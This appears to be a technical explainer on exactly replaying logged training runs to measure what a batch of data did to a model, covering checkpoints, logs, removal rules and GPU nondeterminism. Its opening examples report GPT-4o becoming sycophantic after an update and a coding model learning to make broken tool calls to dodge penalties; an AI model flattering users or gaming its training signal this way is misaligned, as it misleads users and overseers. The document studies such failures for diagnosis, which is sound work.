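# Exact replay of logged training runs to find what a batch of data did to a model

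## Training as a computation that can be run again

Exact replay measures what one batch of training data did to a machine-learning model. Engineers start from a copy of the model saved before the batch was used, rerun the recorded training without the batch, and compare the result with the model trained with it. The method relies on training being a computation that produces the same model when the starting point, the data, the order of the data and the arithmetic are all the same. It is less clear whether a real training system can meet those conditions.

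Replay is most useful for models that developers keep training after release. Suppose such a model has gone through dozens of rounds of training and now flatters its users or cheats at its tasks, and someone suspects a batch of data from a few weeks ago. That batch may have caused the problem, either alone or only in combination with others. The problem may also be older than the batch, or a later batch may have caused it.

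Something close to this happened to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The update of April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic, even validating doubts and urging impulsive actions, and OpenAI began rolling the update back three days later. It combined several changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was only that each "may have played a part" once they were combined.

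Other developers update far more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into training signals and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace, a year would produce about 1,750 versions. The model has also learned bad habits from this process. At first the engineers discarded every example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

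Investigators usually work from associations. When OpenAI's models began to mention goblins in their metaphors, the company found that one personality setting, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports that, in 76.2% of the datasets in an audit, the reward signal for that personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers without them. This is good circumstantial evidence, but it doesn't show how often the models would have mentioned goblins without that reward. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, and it reported no run in which it changed only the reward. According to *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), developers generally lack a principled way to find the data behind a behavior, so they patch the symptom, and the failure is prone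 to return after a later update.

### Steps, updates and checkpoints

A neural network uses numbers called weights to turn an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The training program takes a group of examples, called a batch, and computes the loss, a number that is higher when the model's outputs fit the examples worse. It also computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Then it changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. Each such update is called an optimizer step.

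People also use "batch" for any data that arrives together. The suspect batch is the set of training examples whose effect we want to find, and those examples may fill a single optimizer step or be spread across thousands.

Most optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes, also keep a memory of earlier steps. With momentum, for example, part of each step's movement carries over into the next. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, write the rule (here without weight decay, a term that pulls weights toward zero) as

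$$v_{k+1} = \mu v_k + G_k, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k v_{k+1},$$

where θ stands for the weights, G for the gradient, η for the learning rate, v for the accumulated velocity and μ for the share of it that survives from one step to the next. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. Such averages and counters make up the optimizer state. They matter because, as Abdullah X (2025) points out in *Unlearning at Scale*, two models with equal weights but different Adam averages need not develop in the same way from then on. A checkpoint, in the sense that replay requires, is therefore a saved copy of both the weights and the optimizer state at one point in training.

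Training programs also use random numbers, for instance to shuffle the data or to briefly switch off parts of the network (a technique called dropout). A program computes these numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence of numbers.

An update is one training job on an existing model, usually made of many optimizer steps. The update history is the ordered series of updates that produced the current model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) writes training as a recursion, $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, g_t)$, which can describe an update history of any length. The state $s_t$ holds the weights and the optimizer's averages, $g_t$ is the gradient on the current batch, and $h_t$ is the optimizer's rule. The first state, the batches and the rules together determine the last state.

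### The model that training would have produced

Attribution means measuring how much given training data changed a given behavior of a model. This requires comparing the model with a counterfactual model, the one training would have produced without the suspect batch. Zhang and colleagues borrow the potential outcomes framework from statistics, which defines the effect of a treatment as the outcome with it minus the outcome without it. Their treatment is a stage of training. The counterfactual run skips that stage's optimizer steps and carries out all the others, and the effect is the final model's score on some test minus the counterfactual model's score.

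We can compute how a model would have turned out without a particular batch by running the training again without it. Medicine can't do the same for a patient, because someone who took a drug cannot also have gone without it.

In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to a single example, with a definition that goes back to Hara and colleagues (2019). They remove the example from the step that used it, continue training on the same later batches, and compare the final model's loss on a test example with that of the model trained with the example.

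A model with one weight is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the weight w starts at 0 and each step moves it halfway to the current data point. The data are 2, 4, 10 and 4, and the 10 is suspect.

| Data point | w in the original run | w without the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 (suspect) | 6.25 | 2.5 (step skipped) |
| 4 | 5.125 | 3.25 |

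The suspect's effect on the final weight is 5.125 − 3.25 = 1.875.

The second run is needed because the last step changed how much the suspect step affected the final weight. The suspect step added 6.25 − 2.5 = 3.75 to the weight. The last step then moved the weight halfway to 4, starting from 6.25 in one run and 2.5 in the other, which halved the gap between the runs to 1.875. Subtracting the full 3.75 from the final weight therefore removes twice as much as it should, giving 1.375 instead of the 3.25 that the second run produces.

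The same thing happens in a large network, where the later steps do not act by a uniform halving. Wang and colleagues approximate the change in test loss from removing an example z* at step s as

$$\eta_s \, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, z_{\text{test}})^{\top} \left[ \prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k) \right] \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z^*).$$

The last factor is the gradient that z* contributed to its step, and the first gradient translates a change in the final weights into a change in test loss. Each later step adds one factor between them, in which H is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. In the one-weight example, the loss is half the squared distance from w to the data point, the learning rate is ½ and the curvature is 1, so each later step multiplies the effect of z* by 1 − ½ = ½. In a real network, the factors are very large matrices that can shrink an effect in some directions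 and, where the curvature is negative, enlarge it in others. Later data on the same subject tend to shrink it. In an illustration from Wang and colleagues, an early text on quantum computing affects the final model less if many similar texts follow.

The effect of an example thus depends on its position. The 10 would have had an effect of 0.625 on the final weight if it had come first in the series, and 3.375 if it had come last. Influence functions, the best-known family of estimates that take little compute, use only the finished model and give identical examples the same score regardless of position. Earlier examples have less effect in the one-weight model, but large models are less regular. When Wang and colleagues estimated the influence of each batch on a language model with 410 million weights, it was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose again toward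 the end.

An exact replay also needs the optimizer state, as a small change to the example shows. If each step also carries over half of the previous step's movement, the weight goes 1, 3, 7.5, 8. It rises on the final step even though the data point is 4, because half of the large jump toward 10 carries over. Skipping the suspect but keeping the movement carried over from the step before it gives 4.5. An engineer who had saved only the weight would restart from 3 with no carried movement, get 3.5, and overstate the suspect's effect by 1.

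### Retraining as the reference standard

Statisticians have long deleted a case and refitted the model to see what changes. Cook and Weisberg called this *case deletion diagnostics* in 1982, according to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022). The survey describes the modern version, leave-one-out influence, as the oldest and simplest of the measures it covers. This method takes a lot of compute, because scoring all n training examples requires training n + 1 models.

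Researchers have built many methods for estimating what retraining would show, and they test the estimates by actually retraining. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that exact counterfactuals require retraining and that researchers usually support new methods by showing that they agree with it. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from the training data of a small image classifier, retrained it each time, and compared the true losses with the predicted ones. Existing methods' predictions had a correlation of 0.25 with the true losses, while their own method, which differentiates through the whole training run, reached 0.96. On a language model with two billion weights, the existing methods did no better than random guessing.

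Intuition about which data are harmful needs the same check. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on thousands of examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a broad set of questions were misaligned. They estimated each example's influence, then retrained the model with different fifths of the data removed. The rate fell to about 40% without the most influential fifth, rose to almost 55% without the least influential fifth, and hardly changed without a random fifth. Someone who had read the examples and counted the bad ones would not have predicted these differences, because every example removed was bad advice.

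*Prototype Language Models* (2026) argues that retraining is an important target but not the only ground truth for explaining one particular model. Another approach is to identify which internal components a training example and a behavior share, then alter those components and see what happens to the behavior. This is a reasonable way to explain how a finished model works, but it does not settle whether the model would have misbehaved without the batch, which is what an investigator who suspects that batch wants to know.

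Training on the same data with a different seed gives a different model, so a new run without the suspect batch differs from the original because of both the missing batch and the new seed. Paulo and colleagues averaged over this variation by training twelve models for each filter, with varying seeds and data orders, to measure the data's typical effect. *LoRIF* (2026) also paired its runs. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one small language model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed had the same initial weights and data order.

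Averages over many training runs describe the training procedure, but a misbehaving model comes from one run. Ilyas and Engstrom use the term "single-model attribution" for the narrower problem of working out how a specific model would have behaved if its training data had been different. They fix the initial weights, the data order and every other source of randomness, so that any difference in output comes from the change in the data.

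An investigator can answer that narrower question with replay, which computes the counterfactual run itself. Testing one suspect batch takes only one more run, which can start from the last checkpoint before the batch. It requires a clean checkpoint, a complete log of the training that followed, arithmetic that repeats exactly, and a stated rule for removing the batch. Wang and colleagues call exact computation infeasible because it means training again for each removal, and they are surely right when the goal is to score every example in a large corpus.

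## Recording a run and replaying it without a suspect batch

Training teams already return to checkpoints and rerun short stretches of training, mostly to recover from failures. *Scaling Up Models and Data with t5x and seqio* (2022) describes a data library that gives every example a fixed place in the order, so that engineers can restart from any point and skip batches that make training unstable. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that, while training a model with 375 billion weights, the team returned 40 times to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one. Recovery only requires that training continue stably, but attributing an effect to a suspect batch also requires the second run to match the first in everything except that batch.

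The most complete worked example comes from research on deleting personal data. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased. A developer who receives such a request after training may want the same kind of counterfactual model as an investigator with a suspect batch. Abdullah X first posted a study of this problem on August 17, 2025, and demonstrated the procedure on a tiny model running on a CPU. In the current version, subtitled *State-Exact Trace-Preserving Deletion in Billion-Parameter Language Models*, the procedure runs on a GPU with models of up to 2.8 billion weights.

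### The execution plan and the log

The batch for one optimizer step is often too large for a GPU's memory, so the training program splits it into microbatches. It computes a gradient for each microbatch, adds the gradients up, and then updates the weights once. A log of the run needs an entry for every microbatch because the split affects both the random draws and the rounding.

Before training starts, Abdullah X's system writes an execution plan with one entry per microbatch. Entry j is

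$$p_j = (I_j, s_j, \eta_j, u_j, a_j),$$

where I is the ordered list of example identifiers, s the seed, η the learning rate and u the number of the optimizer step. The last item, a, is 1 if the microbatch completes its step and 0 otherwise.

Before processing each microbatch, the program resets all its random-number generators to a seed derived from a base seed and the microbatch's position in the plan. If it set the seed only once, at the start of the run, the draws for each microbatch would depend on how many random numbers all the earlier ones used. Removing one example could then shift every later draw, and the models trained with and without it would differ for reasons unrelated to the example's content. Resetting the generators confines any such shift to the microbatch that contained the example.

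During training, the program records what it does in a write-ahead log, a kind of file that databases use to restore their contents after a crash. Each microbatch adds 32 bytes to the log.

| Field | Bytes | Use in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Tag computed from the ordered identifiers | 8 | Checks that the list of examples is the right one |
| Seed | 8 | Reproduces the random draws |
| Learning rate | 4 | Sets the optimizer to the value used originally |
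| Optimizer step number | 4 | Assigns the microbatch to its step |
| Microbatch length | 2 | Checks the shape of the microbatch |
| Flags | 2 | Mark the end of a step |
| Checksum | 4 | Reveals damage to the record |

The identifiers are in a separate file, the manifest. The eight-byte tag is too short to protect against deliberate tampering, so the system also computes a SHA-256 hash of each whole file. The hash is a short string computed from the file's contents, and for practical purposes two files that differ in even one bit have different hashes. Before a replay, the program checks every record's length and checksum, compares the manifest with the tags, and verifies both hashes.

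The log is small. In the first version of the study, Abdullah X estimates 25.6 megabytes for 800,000 microbatches, not counting the manifest. But the log contains no training text, so the developer must also keep the tokenized examples (the text as sequences of numbers the model reads) exactly as the original run used them.

The code and settings that produced a batch are not always enough to rebuild it exactly. *BatchWeave* (2026), which describes a storage system for training data, explains that when several programs prepare data at the same time, their output can arrive in a different order each time, which changes the recomputed batch. BatchWeave therefore keeps the history of batches as a permanent record.

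Even a perfect record of the batches doesn't guarantee that a replay will repeat the same arithmetic. *Zephon* (2026) presents a data loader that delivers identical batches when engineers redistribute its work across GPUs, but warns that the resulting models may still differ, because a different arrangement of GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order. For this reason, Abdullah X includes the software versions, the device, the number format and PyTorch's deterministic settings among the conditions for an exact replay.

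### Choosing the checkpoint

In this system, the program saves checkpoint k immediately before optimizer step k. To remove a set of examples, it finds the earliest step that used any of them and loads the latest checkpoint saved before that step. Suppose the run has checkpoints 0, 100, 200 and 300. If the suspect batch first appears in step 237, the replay starts from checkpoint 200. If it first appears in step 300, the replay can start from checkpoint 300, because the program saved that checkpoint before training on the batch.

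The search has to cover every use of every suspect example, since training often passes over the same data more than once. The first version of the study also widens each request to include near-duplicates and paraphrases before looking for a checkpoint, so that the information does not stay in the training data under another identifier. Leaving these copies in is also reasonable, but the replay then measures the effect of the particular examples removed rather than the effect of what they contain.

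A replay can run without any visible fault and still give the wrong result if it starts from a checkpoint saved after the model trained on some of the examples to be removed. Abdullah X used such a checkpoint in an early test. The replay ran normally, but at least one of its final weights differed by 0.029 from the corresponding weight in a reference run without those examples.

It can be hard to tell where the problem behind a loss spike (a sudden jump in the training loss) began. *K2-Horizon* describes a spike near step 200,520. The training system then resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, but it got past that stretch only after returning to step 200,000. The state saved at step 200,500 may already have been unstable.

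*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested the usual remedy of skipping batches that seem to set off a spike. Whenever a batch's loss was more than seven standard deviations above its recent level, the program skipped the batch and restored an earlier optimizer state. The spikes came back later. The paper concludes that the underlying cause was probably an instability in the weights and optimizer state, and that skipping batches treated a symptom. Someone who replayed the run without one of those batches, and stopped once the spike disappeared, would have wrongly blamed the batch. A replay without a suspect batch should therefore continue to the update where the bad behavior was originally observed, even if the first few hundred steps look convincing.

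### The identity replay as a control

Before removing the suspect batch, the investigator replays the logged training from the chosen checkpoint with all the data. This identity replay must match the original run's final weights and optimizer state bit for bit. If it doesn't, something is missing from the log or the arithmetic is not deterministic, and a later run without the suspect batch would differ from the original because of that problem as well as the missing batch.

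The program hashes the weights and the optimizer state separately at the end of each run, and both hashes must match across the runs. Abdullah X obtained exact matches on two models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The identity replay reproduced all 162,322,944 stored numbers of Pythia 160M and all 2,775,208,960 of Pythia 2.8B, along with the optimizer state of each. Mismatched hashes don't show how far apart two models are, so finding the fault requires comparing the models number by number, including at earlier steps.

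It is better to run this check early, because an engineer who finds a missing field in the first week can add it, but after a year of updates the information may be gone. The first version of the study sets out a routine to run before anyone needs the log. The program trains for 100 steps twice and compares the results, replays 100 steps from a checkpoint and compares those, and then scans the log for gaps and damaged records. Any mismatch blocks the use of replay until someone fixes it.

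Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, used a related control in an experiment on single training examples. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, four for each of eight seeds. Models with the same seed received the same data until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, one continued unchanged, and each of the other three had one of the batch's 256 rows replaced with a new text. The SHA-256 hashes of the weights at step 199 matched within each seed, across two machines, and differed between seeds. The replaced row was therefore the only intended difference between models with the same seed from step 200 on. These hashes test only the steps before the change, whereas an identity replay also tests the steps after it, through to the final model.

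They also checked that the program had trained on the intended text. Each run checked the inserted passage against a recorded hash. Afterwards they reloaded the checkpoints from step 199, recomputed the loss on every token of the new row, and compared the results with those logged during training. All 24 rows matched, with a largest difference of 0.0000043 on any token. An investigator running a removal replay needs to know instead that the suspect examples were absent. Abdullah X ensures this by building a new data store without them. When the replay reaches one of their identifiers, it inserts a dummy example without looking anything up, so it cannot train on the removed text by mistake.

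### Rules for leaving data out

A removal replay starts from the same checkpoint and follows the same log, but the suspect batch contributes nothing. The replays here are frozen-log replays, so all later training data stay as logged. We still have to specify what happens to the places that the removed examples occupied in their microbatches. Suppose each microbatch holds four examples, and examples 6 and 7 are suspect.

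| Rule | Microbatch 1 | Microbatch 2 | Microbatch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| Keep the slot with zero weight | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, dummy, dummy, 8 | 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| Drop the row | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 8 | 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| Repack the remaining data | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 8, 9, 10 | 11, 12 |

To delete an example, Abdullah X keeps its slot in the microbatch and fills it with a dummy. The dummy passes through the network like any other example, but the program multiplies its loss by zero. The microbatch keeps its shape, and the remaining examples keep their positions, seeds, learning rates and step numbers. Abdullah X calls this trace-preserving deletion.

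Dropping the row can change the computed sum of the gradients of examples 5 and 8, even though the sum is mathematically the same either way. A program usually draws the random numbers for dropout as one block covering the whole microbatch, so example 8 can receive different draws when the block is smaller. A GPU may also add the numbers in a different order when the array has a different shape, which changes the rounding. The first version of the study includes a proof that covers dropped rows, provided every remaining example keeps its own draws and the order of additions stays fixed. Keeping the slot meets both conditions more dependably.

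Repacking changes much more. Every example after the removed ones moves forward, so examples 9 and 10 now share a microbatch with 5 and 8, and some later examples may move to a different optimizer step with a different learning rate. The run may also have fewer steps. This makes repacking less useful for measuring the batch's effect, because the result also reflects the rearrangement of everything after the batch. Still, repacking is probably what most people imagine training without the batch to mean, and it may be what a developer who had never collected those data would have done.

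On Pythia 160M, Abdullah X compared all three rules in four removals: 0.1% of the examples from early in training, 1% from the middle, 1% from late in training, and a random 5%. In every case, dropping the rows and repacking the data each produced a model a measurable distance from the one produced by keeping the slots. The study concludes only that the rules are different computations with different results, and does not argue that its own rule is the one correct meaning of deletion. An investigator should therefore choose the rule before seeing any results and report it with them.

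The distance between two models' weights is also a poor guide to how differently the models behave. Speck and Shepard inserted three passages, one about a real stand-in drummer for the Beatles, one about an invented pianist, and one of random characters. At the end of training, the models given each passage were at average distances of 233.4, 236.9 and 234.8 from the unchanged model with the same seed. That is around 44% of the distance between two models with different seeds, which is large for one row of text, and it hardly depended on what the text was. The measurable distances on Pythia 160M therefore do not show that the choice of rule would change a model's behavior.

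Speck and Shepard's design also amounts to another removal rule, replacing the suspect example with different text. This measures the effect of one text relative to the other. The unchanged model had a different text throughout the row, so to isolate a 194-token passage they had to compare two altered models whose new rows differed only in that passage. Replacement suits an investigator who wants to know what would have happened if the batch had been correct, for instance if human raters had labeled the same answers properly. Zero weight is the more natural choice for a batch that should never have been included.

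### Averaged losses and empty steps

Even when the replay keeps the slot, the effect of removing an example also depends on how the program combines the examples' losses. Suppose the gradients of four examples for one weight are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the last example is suspect. If the program sums the losses, removing that example lowers the total gradient from 12 to 6 and leaves the other three contributions unchanged.

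Many training programs take an average instead. Here the four examples total 12, so the original average is 3. If the suspect is removed, the program may divide the remaining 6 by three and get 2, although those three examples contributed only 1.5 to the original average. Each would then have a weight of one third instead of one quarter. The difference between the two models would reflect both the missing example and the greater weight on the others.

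Abdullah X avoids this by requiring a summed loss in both the original run and the replay. A program that averages could get much the same result by still dividing by the original count of four, provided the developer has logged that count. For language models the count is often the number of tokens, so one long document can change it considerably. According to the study, other ways of scaling the loss define different but legitimate counterfactuals.

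A summed loss keeps the other examples' gradients from being rescaled when the batch is removed, but their effects on the weights can still change. Adam divides by a running average of squared gradients, so removing a large gradient also changes how far later gradients move the weights. The replay should include this change because it is a real effect of removing the batch.

Another rule covers optimizer steps in which every example is suspect, which will often occur when the suspect batch arrived as a separate training job. The program could skip such a step or carry it out with a gradient of zero. With AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, a step with zero gradient shrinks the running averages, but they continue to change the weights. Weight decay also still applies, and the step counter, which Adam uses to correct its averages, goes up by one.

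In the one-weight example, where each step carries over half of the previous movement, the weight is 3 just before the suspect step, and its last movement was 2. If the replay skips that step, the final weight is 4.5, as before, and the last movement is 1.5. If the replay instead runs the step with a zero gradient, the carried-over movement takes the weight to 4, and the final step moves it by 0.5, also to 4.5.

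The weights match by coincidence, but the optimizer states differ because the last movement was 1.5 in one run and 0.5 in the other. After one more data point of 4, the weights would be 5 and 4.5. A check that compared only the weights would have found these two runs identical, so the hashes must cover the optimizer state too.

Abdullah X's rule is to skip a step with no remaining data, leaving the weights, the running averages and the step counter unchanged. Taking the step anyway would also be a coherent rule, but it would produce a different counterfactual model. Many programs compute the learning rate from the number of steps taken so far, so after a skipped step they would apply the wrong rate to every later step. The replay therefore always uses the logged rate.

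### The proof and the exactness results

Comparing a removal replay with the original model cannot show that the replay is correct, because the original trained on the suspect data and should differ. Abdullah X therefore does a separate reference run without that data and compares the replay with it. A short proof by induction shows why the two must agree.

Let S_t stand for the weights θ_t and the optimizer state just before step t, and let F be the set of removed examples. With a summed loss, the gradient for the step is

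$$G_t = \sum_{j:\,u_j = t} \;\; \sum_{i \in I_j \setminus F} \nabla \ell(\theta_t;\, z_i, s_j),$$

which adds up the gradients of the remaining examples z_i in all the microbatches of that step. If at least one example remains, the optimizer computes the next state as

$$S_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(S_t,\, G_t,\, \eta_t),$$

and if none remains, the next state is simply S_t.

Both runs load the same checkpoint, so they begin in the same state. If they are in the same state before step t, they are also in the same state before step t + 1. This is because they process the same examples in the same positions with the same seeds, so deterministic arithmetic gives them the same gradient. They also take the same learning rate from the log and apply the same rule to empty steps. By induction, they end in the same state. An identity replay, where F is empty, must reproduce the original model for the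 same reason.

The proof is easy because it assumes that the log is complete, that the checkpoint restores every bit, and that the GPU returns the same result when it repeats a calculation. The experiments test whether a real training system can satisfy these assumptions over a whole run.

| Model | Data removed | Stored numbers in the model | Replay and reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Early 0.1%, middle 1%, late 1%, random 5% (four separate tests) | 162,322,944 | Identical in all four |
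| Pythia 2.8B | Random 5% | 2,775,208,960 | Identical |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 400 of 4,000 examples | 1,498,482,688 | Identical |

The optimizer states also matched in every test. This is strong evidence that the method works on models with billions of weights, and it goes well beyond the first version of the study, whose only exact match came from a run of six optimizer steps. The result does not depend on a peculiarity of Pythia, because it also held for Llama, a different family of models made by Meta. The tests that removed a random 5% of examples show that the bookkeeping also works when the removed examples are scattered across the run, although such removals require rerunning almost all of training.

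### An exact replay with no visible effect

The Llama experiment used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors made for testing unlearning methods. Because these authors don't exist, a model should know about them only from this training. Abdullah X evaluated the models with OpenUnlearning, a standard collection of tests, and the scores on the 400 removed examples were almost the same before and after removal. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two sets of scores, which is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, was 0.015. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

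The experiment lacked the comparisons needed to tell whether the 400 examples affected what the model knew, or whether removing them exactly makes a model forget, so the study draws no conclusion about either. It had no TOFU scores from before the fine-tuning, and no model trained under the same conditions on only the 3,600 remaining examples. TOFU's developers publish a model trained without the 400, but it comes from a different training run, so other differences could account for any gap in scores.

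Another possible explanation is that the model may have learned almost nothing about the fictitious authors, because the fine-tuning used a very low learning rate of 0.0000001. Scores from before the fine-tuning would help to settle this. If they were as good as the scores afterwards, there was hardly any knowledge to remove. The replay is exact even when training had little effect, so an investigator who hopes to explain a bad behavior should first confirm that the behavior changed between the checkpoint and the final model.

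### Limits of the study

All the exact matches on large models come from a single GPU with fixed software. Developers train their largest models on thousands of GPUs that continually exchange partial results, and the study does not show that a replay can be exact on such a system. The first version gives a proof for several GPUs, which assumes that the layout of the work and the order of every addition stay the same, but it does not include an experiment to test this.

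Each test also handles only one removal request. An operator who must honor a new deletion request every week would need to know whether replay stays exact when each removal is applied to the model produced by the previous one. This matters less for attribution, because an investigator can test any suspect batch or combination of batches from the original log and an original checkpoint.

The need to log from the start is more restrictive. Abdullah X describes the system as prospective because the original run must follow the plan, reset its seeds for every microbatch and save suitable checkpoints. Nobody can do this retroactively for an existing model. If a developer starts logging today, they can use replay only to study batches used after the first logged checkpoint.

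The last limit is that the reference run and the replay share the same training code. An error in that code, such as letting a dummy example slightly influence the weights, could affect both runs in the same way and leave their hashes identical. An identity replay would not reveal this error either, because it contains no dummies. A second implementation, written independently, would be a better test, but it is difficult to make two programs agree to the last bit. A simpler check is to replay the same removal twice with different text in the dummy slots. If the dummies contribute nothing, the two final models should be identical.

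## Why the same training run gives different weights on GPUs

The proof in the last section assumes that a GPU returns the same bits whenever it repeats a calculation. With ordinary settings it often doesn't, partly because of rounding, even if the model, data and seeds are the same.

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits, so the numbers it can represent near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. If a program adds 1 to 100,000,000, the result rounds back to 100,000,000. A longer sum therefore depends on its order:

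$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0, \qquad (100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1.$$

The same sum can give different answers on hardware that is working correctly, because the standard for computer arithmetic fixes how each addition rounds but leaves the order of the additions to the program. Much of training also uses number formats with fewer bits, which round more coarsely. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, 256 + 1 gives 256.

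### How the order of addition changes

A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and then combines their partial sums. Suppose the sum is 100,000,000 plus eight 1s, in 32-bit floating point. If one thread adds the 1s to the large number one at a time, each result rounds back to 100,000,000. If a second thread adds up the eight 1s separately, its partial sum is 8, and the total is 100,000,008.

A fixed split gives the same answer every time. Many GPU programs instead use atomic additions, in which each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The hardware ensures that no addition is lost, but the order depends on the threads' timing, which varies from run to run. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated one such operation, scatter-add, on the same inputs and got results that varied by thousandths. When they fixed the order, the results were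 identical to the last bit. *Reproducibility* (2018), the official guidance for the widely used training library PyTorch, gives an example of a similar operation that has no deterministic GPU version. A program that calls it in PyTorch's deterministic mode stops with an error.

The order of addition also depends on which kernel runs. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and a library may have dozens of them for matrix multiplication, each dividing the sums differently. Some software times several kernels and keeps the fastest. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) ran the same search on three types of Nvidia GPU for nine matrix sizes. The search chose the same configuration on all three GPUs for only three sizes. Repeating it on a single GPU changed the choice for one size, because the leading candidates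 were almost equally fast and small timing errors changed which one measured fastest.

Changing the batch size can also change which kernel runs. Yashwanth (*On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, 2025) multiplied the same input by the same matrix, once alone and once in a batch of 16. In bfloat16 the outputs typically differed by about 0.001, though the largest output stayed the largest in all 10,000 trials. The effect can be much more visible in a complete model. Conde, Qi and colleagues (*Reproducible by Seed?*, 2026) generated 100 images with Emu3.5, first one at a time and then in batches. Repeating either procedure gave the same images, but no image generated in a batch was identical to the one generated alone. Neither experiment involved training, but training also depends on kernels that a library chooses by the shape of the data. Both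 results support Abdullah X's rule of keeping a removed example's slot, which preserves the batch's shape.

When a model trains on many GPUs, each GPU computes gradients from its own examples, and the GPUs add these gradients. They can pass partial sums around a ring or combine them along a tree, and the two methods add in different orders. Nvidia's communication library normally chooses a method to suit the network it detects, so a failed network card can change the order partway through a run. When Zheng and colleagues trained the same model over five network layouts, the losses differed by thousandths within 100 steps.

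Changing the number of GPUs has a larger effect, because the training software then divides the work differently and may use different kernels. In another test, moving from 64 healthy GPUs to 128 changed the loss more than including a faulty GPU among the 64 did. A large run replayed on a smaller cluster will therefore probably not match the original, even if the log is complete.

### Differences between GPU generations

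The same code can also give different bits on a newer GPU. One possible cause is the fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes a × b + c and rounds once. Separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0 in two steps, because the product, 1.0201, rounds to 1.02. The fused instruction gives 0.0001. Cooper and colleagues note that a GPU's ordinary cores return the same bits for this instruction on every generation. Differences arise when the compiler fuses the two operations for one GPU and keeps them separate for another.

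Tensor cores, the units that do most of a language model's matrix multiplication, are built to add numbers differently in different GPU generations. Nvidia does not document how they add, but Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked it out in *Hawkeye* by running specially chosen matrices through the tensor cores. With 16-bit inputs, a tensor core of the Ampere generation (such as the A100) adds the first eight of sixteen products to the running total, then the other eight. One of the later Hopper generation (such as the H100) adds all sixteen to the running total in one stage. Both align every number with the largest one and cut off the bits that don't fit, but Ampere keeps 24 bits during the sum and Hopper keeps 25.

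Two small sums, worked out from this description, show that neither design is always more accurate.

| Products to add | Ampere | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 and 2⁻²⁵, all among the first eight | 0 | 2⁻²⁵ |
| 1 and −1 among the first eight, 2⁻²⁸ among the last eight | 2⁻²⁸ | 0 |

Hopper keeps the small number in the first sum because it has an extra bit. In the second sum, Ampere cancels the 1 and −1 before adding the small number, but Hopper aligns the small number with the 1 and loses it.

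These differences are predictable. Badash and colleagues wrote a program that imitates the tensor cores on an ordinary processor, and its results matched the real hardware bit for bit on 100,000 random matrix multiplications. In principle, someone who knows which GPU a run used could recompute the run's matrix multiplications after the GPU has gone out of service. The program is slow, though, and doesn't cover other operations.

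Numbers very close to zero also cause differences. Below a certain size, floating-point numbers have fewer significant digits and are called subnormal. Some compiled programs replace them with zero to save time, while others keep them. Badash and colleagues also found that a bfloat16 product stops affecting a tensor core's sum at a slightly different size on Ampere than on Hopper.

Software settings can hide which arithmetic a program uses. Many nominally 32-bit multiplications run on tensor cores in a format called TF32, which first reduces the precision of the inputs. Cooper and colleagues warn that Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, uses TF32 by default, and that turning TF32 off in PyTorch does not affect Triton's kernels.

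They also ran seven test multiplications through Nvidia's standard library on an A100, an L40S and an H100. None gave the same bits on all three. When two GPUs gave different results, 88–99% of the output numbers differed, though by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. The A100 and L40S results differed on all seven, even though Badash and colleagues found that tensor cores of those two generations add in the same way. The library's choice of kernel is therefore enough to change the bits.

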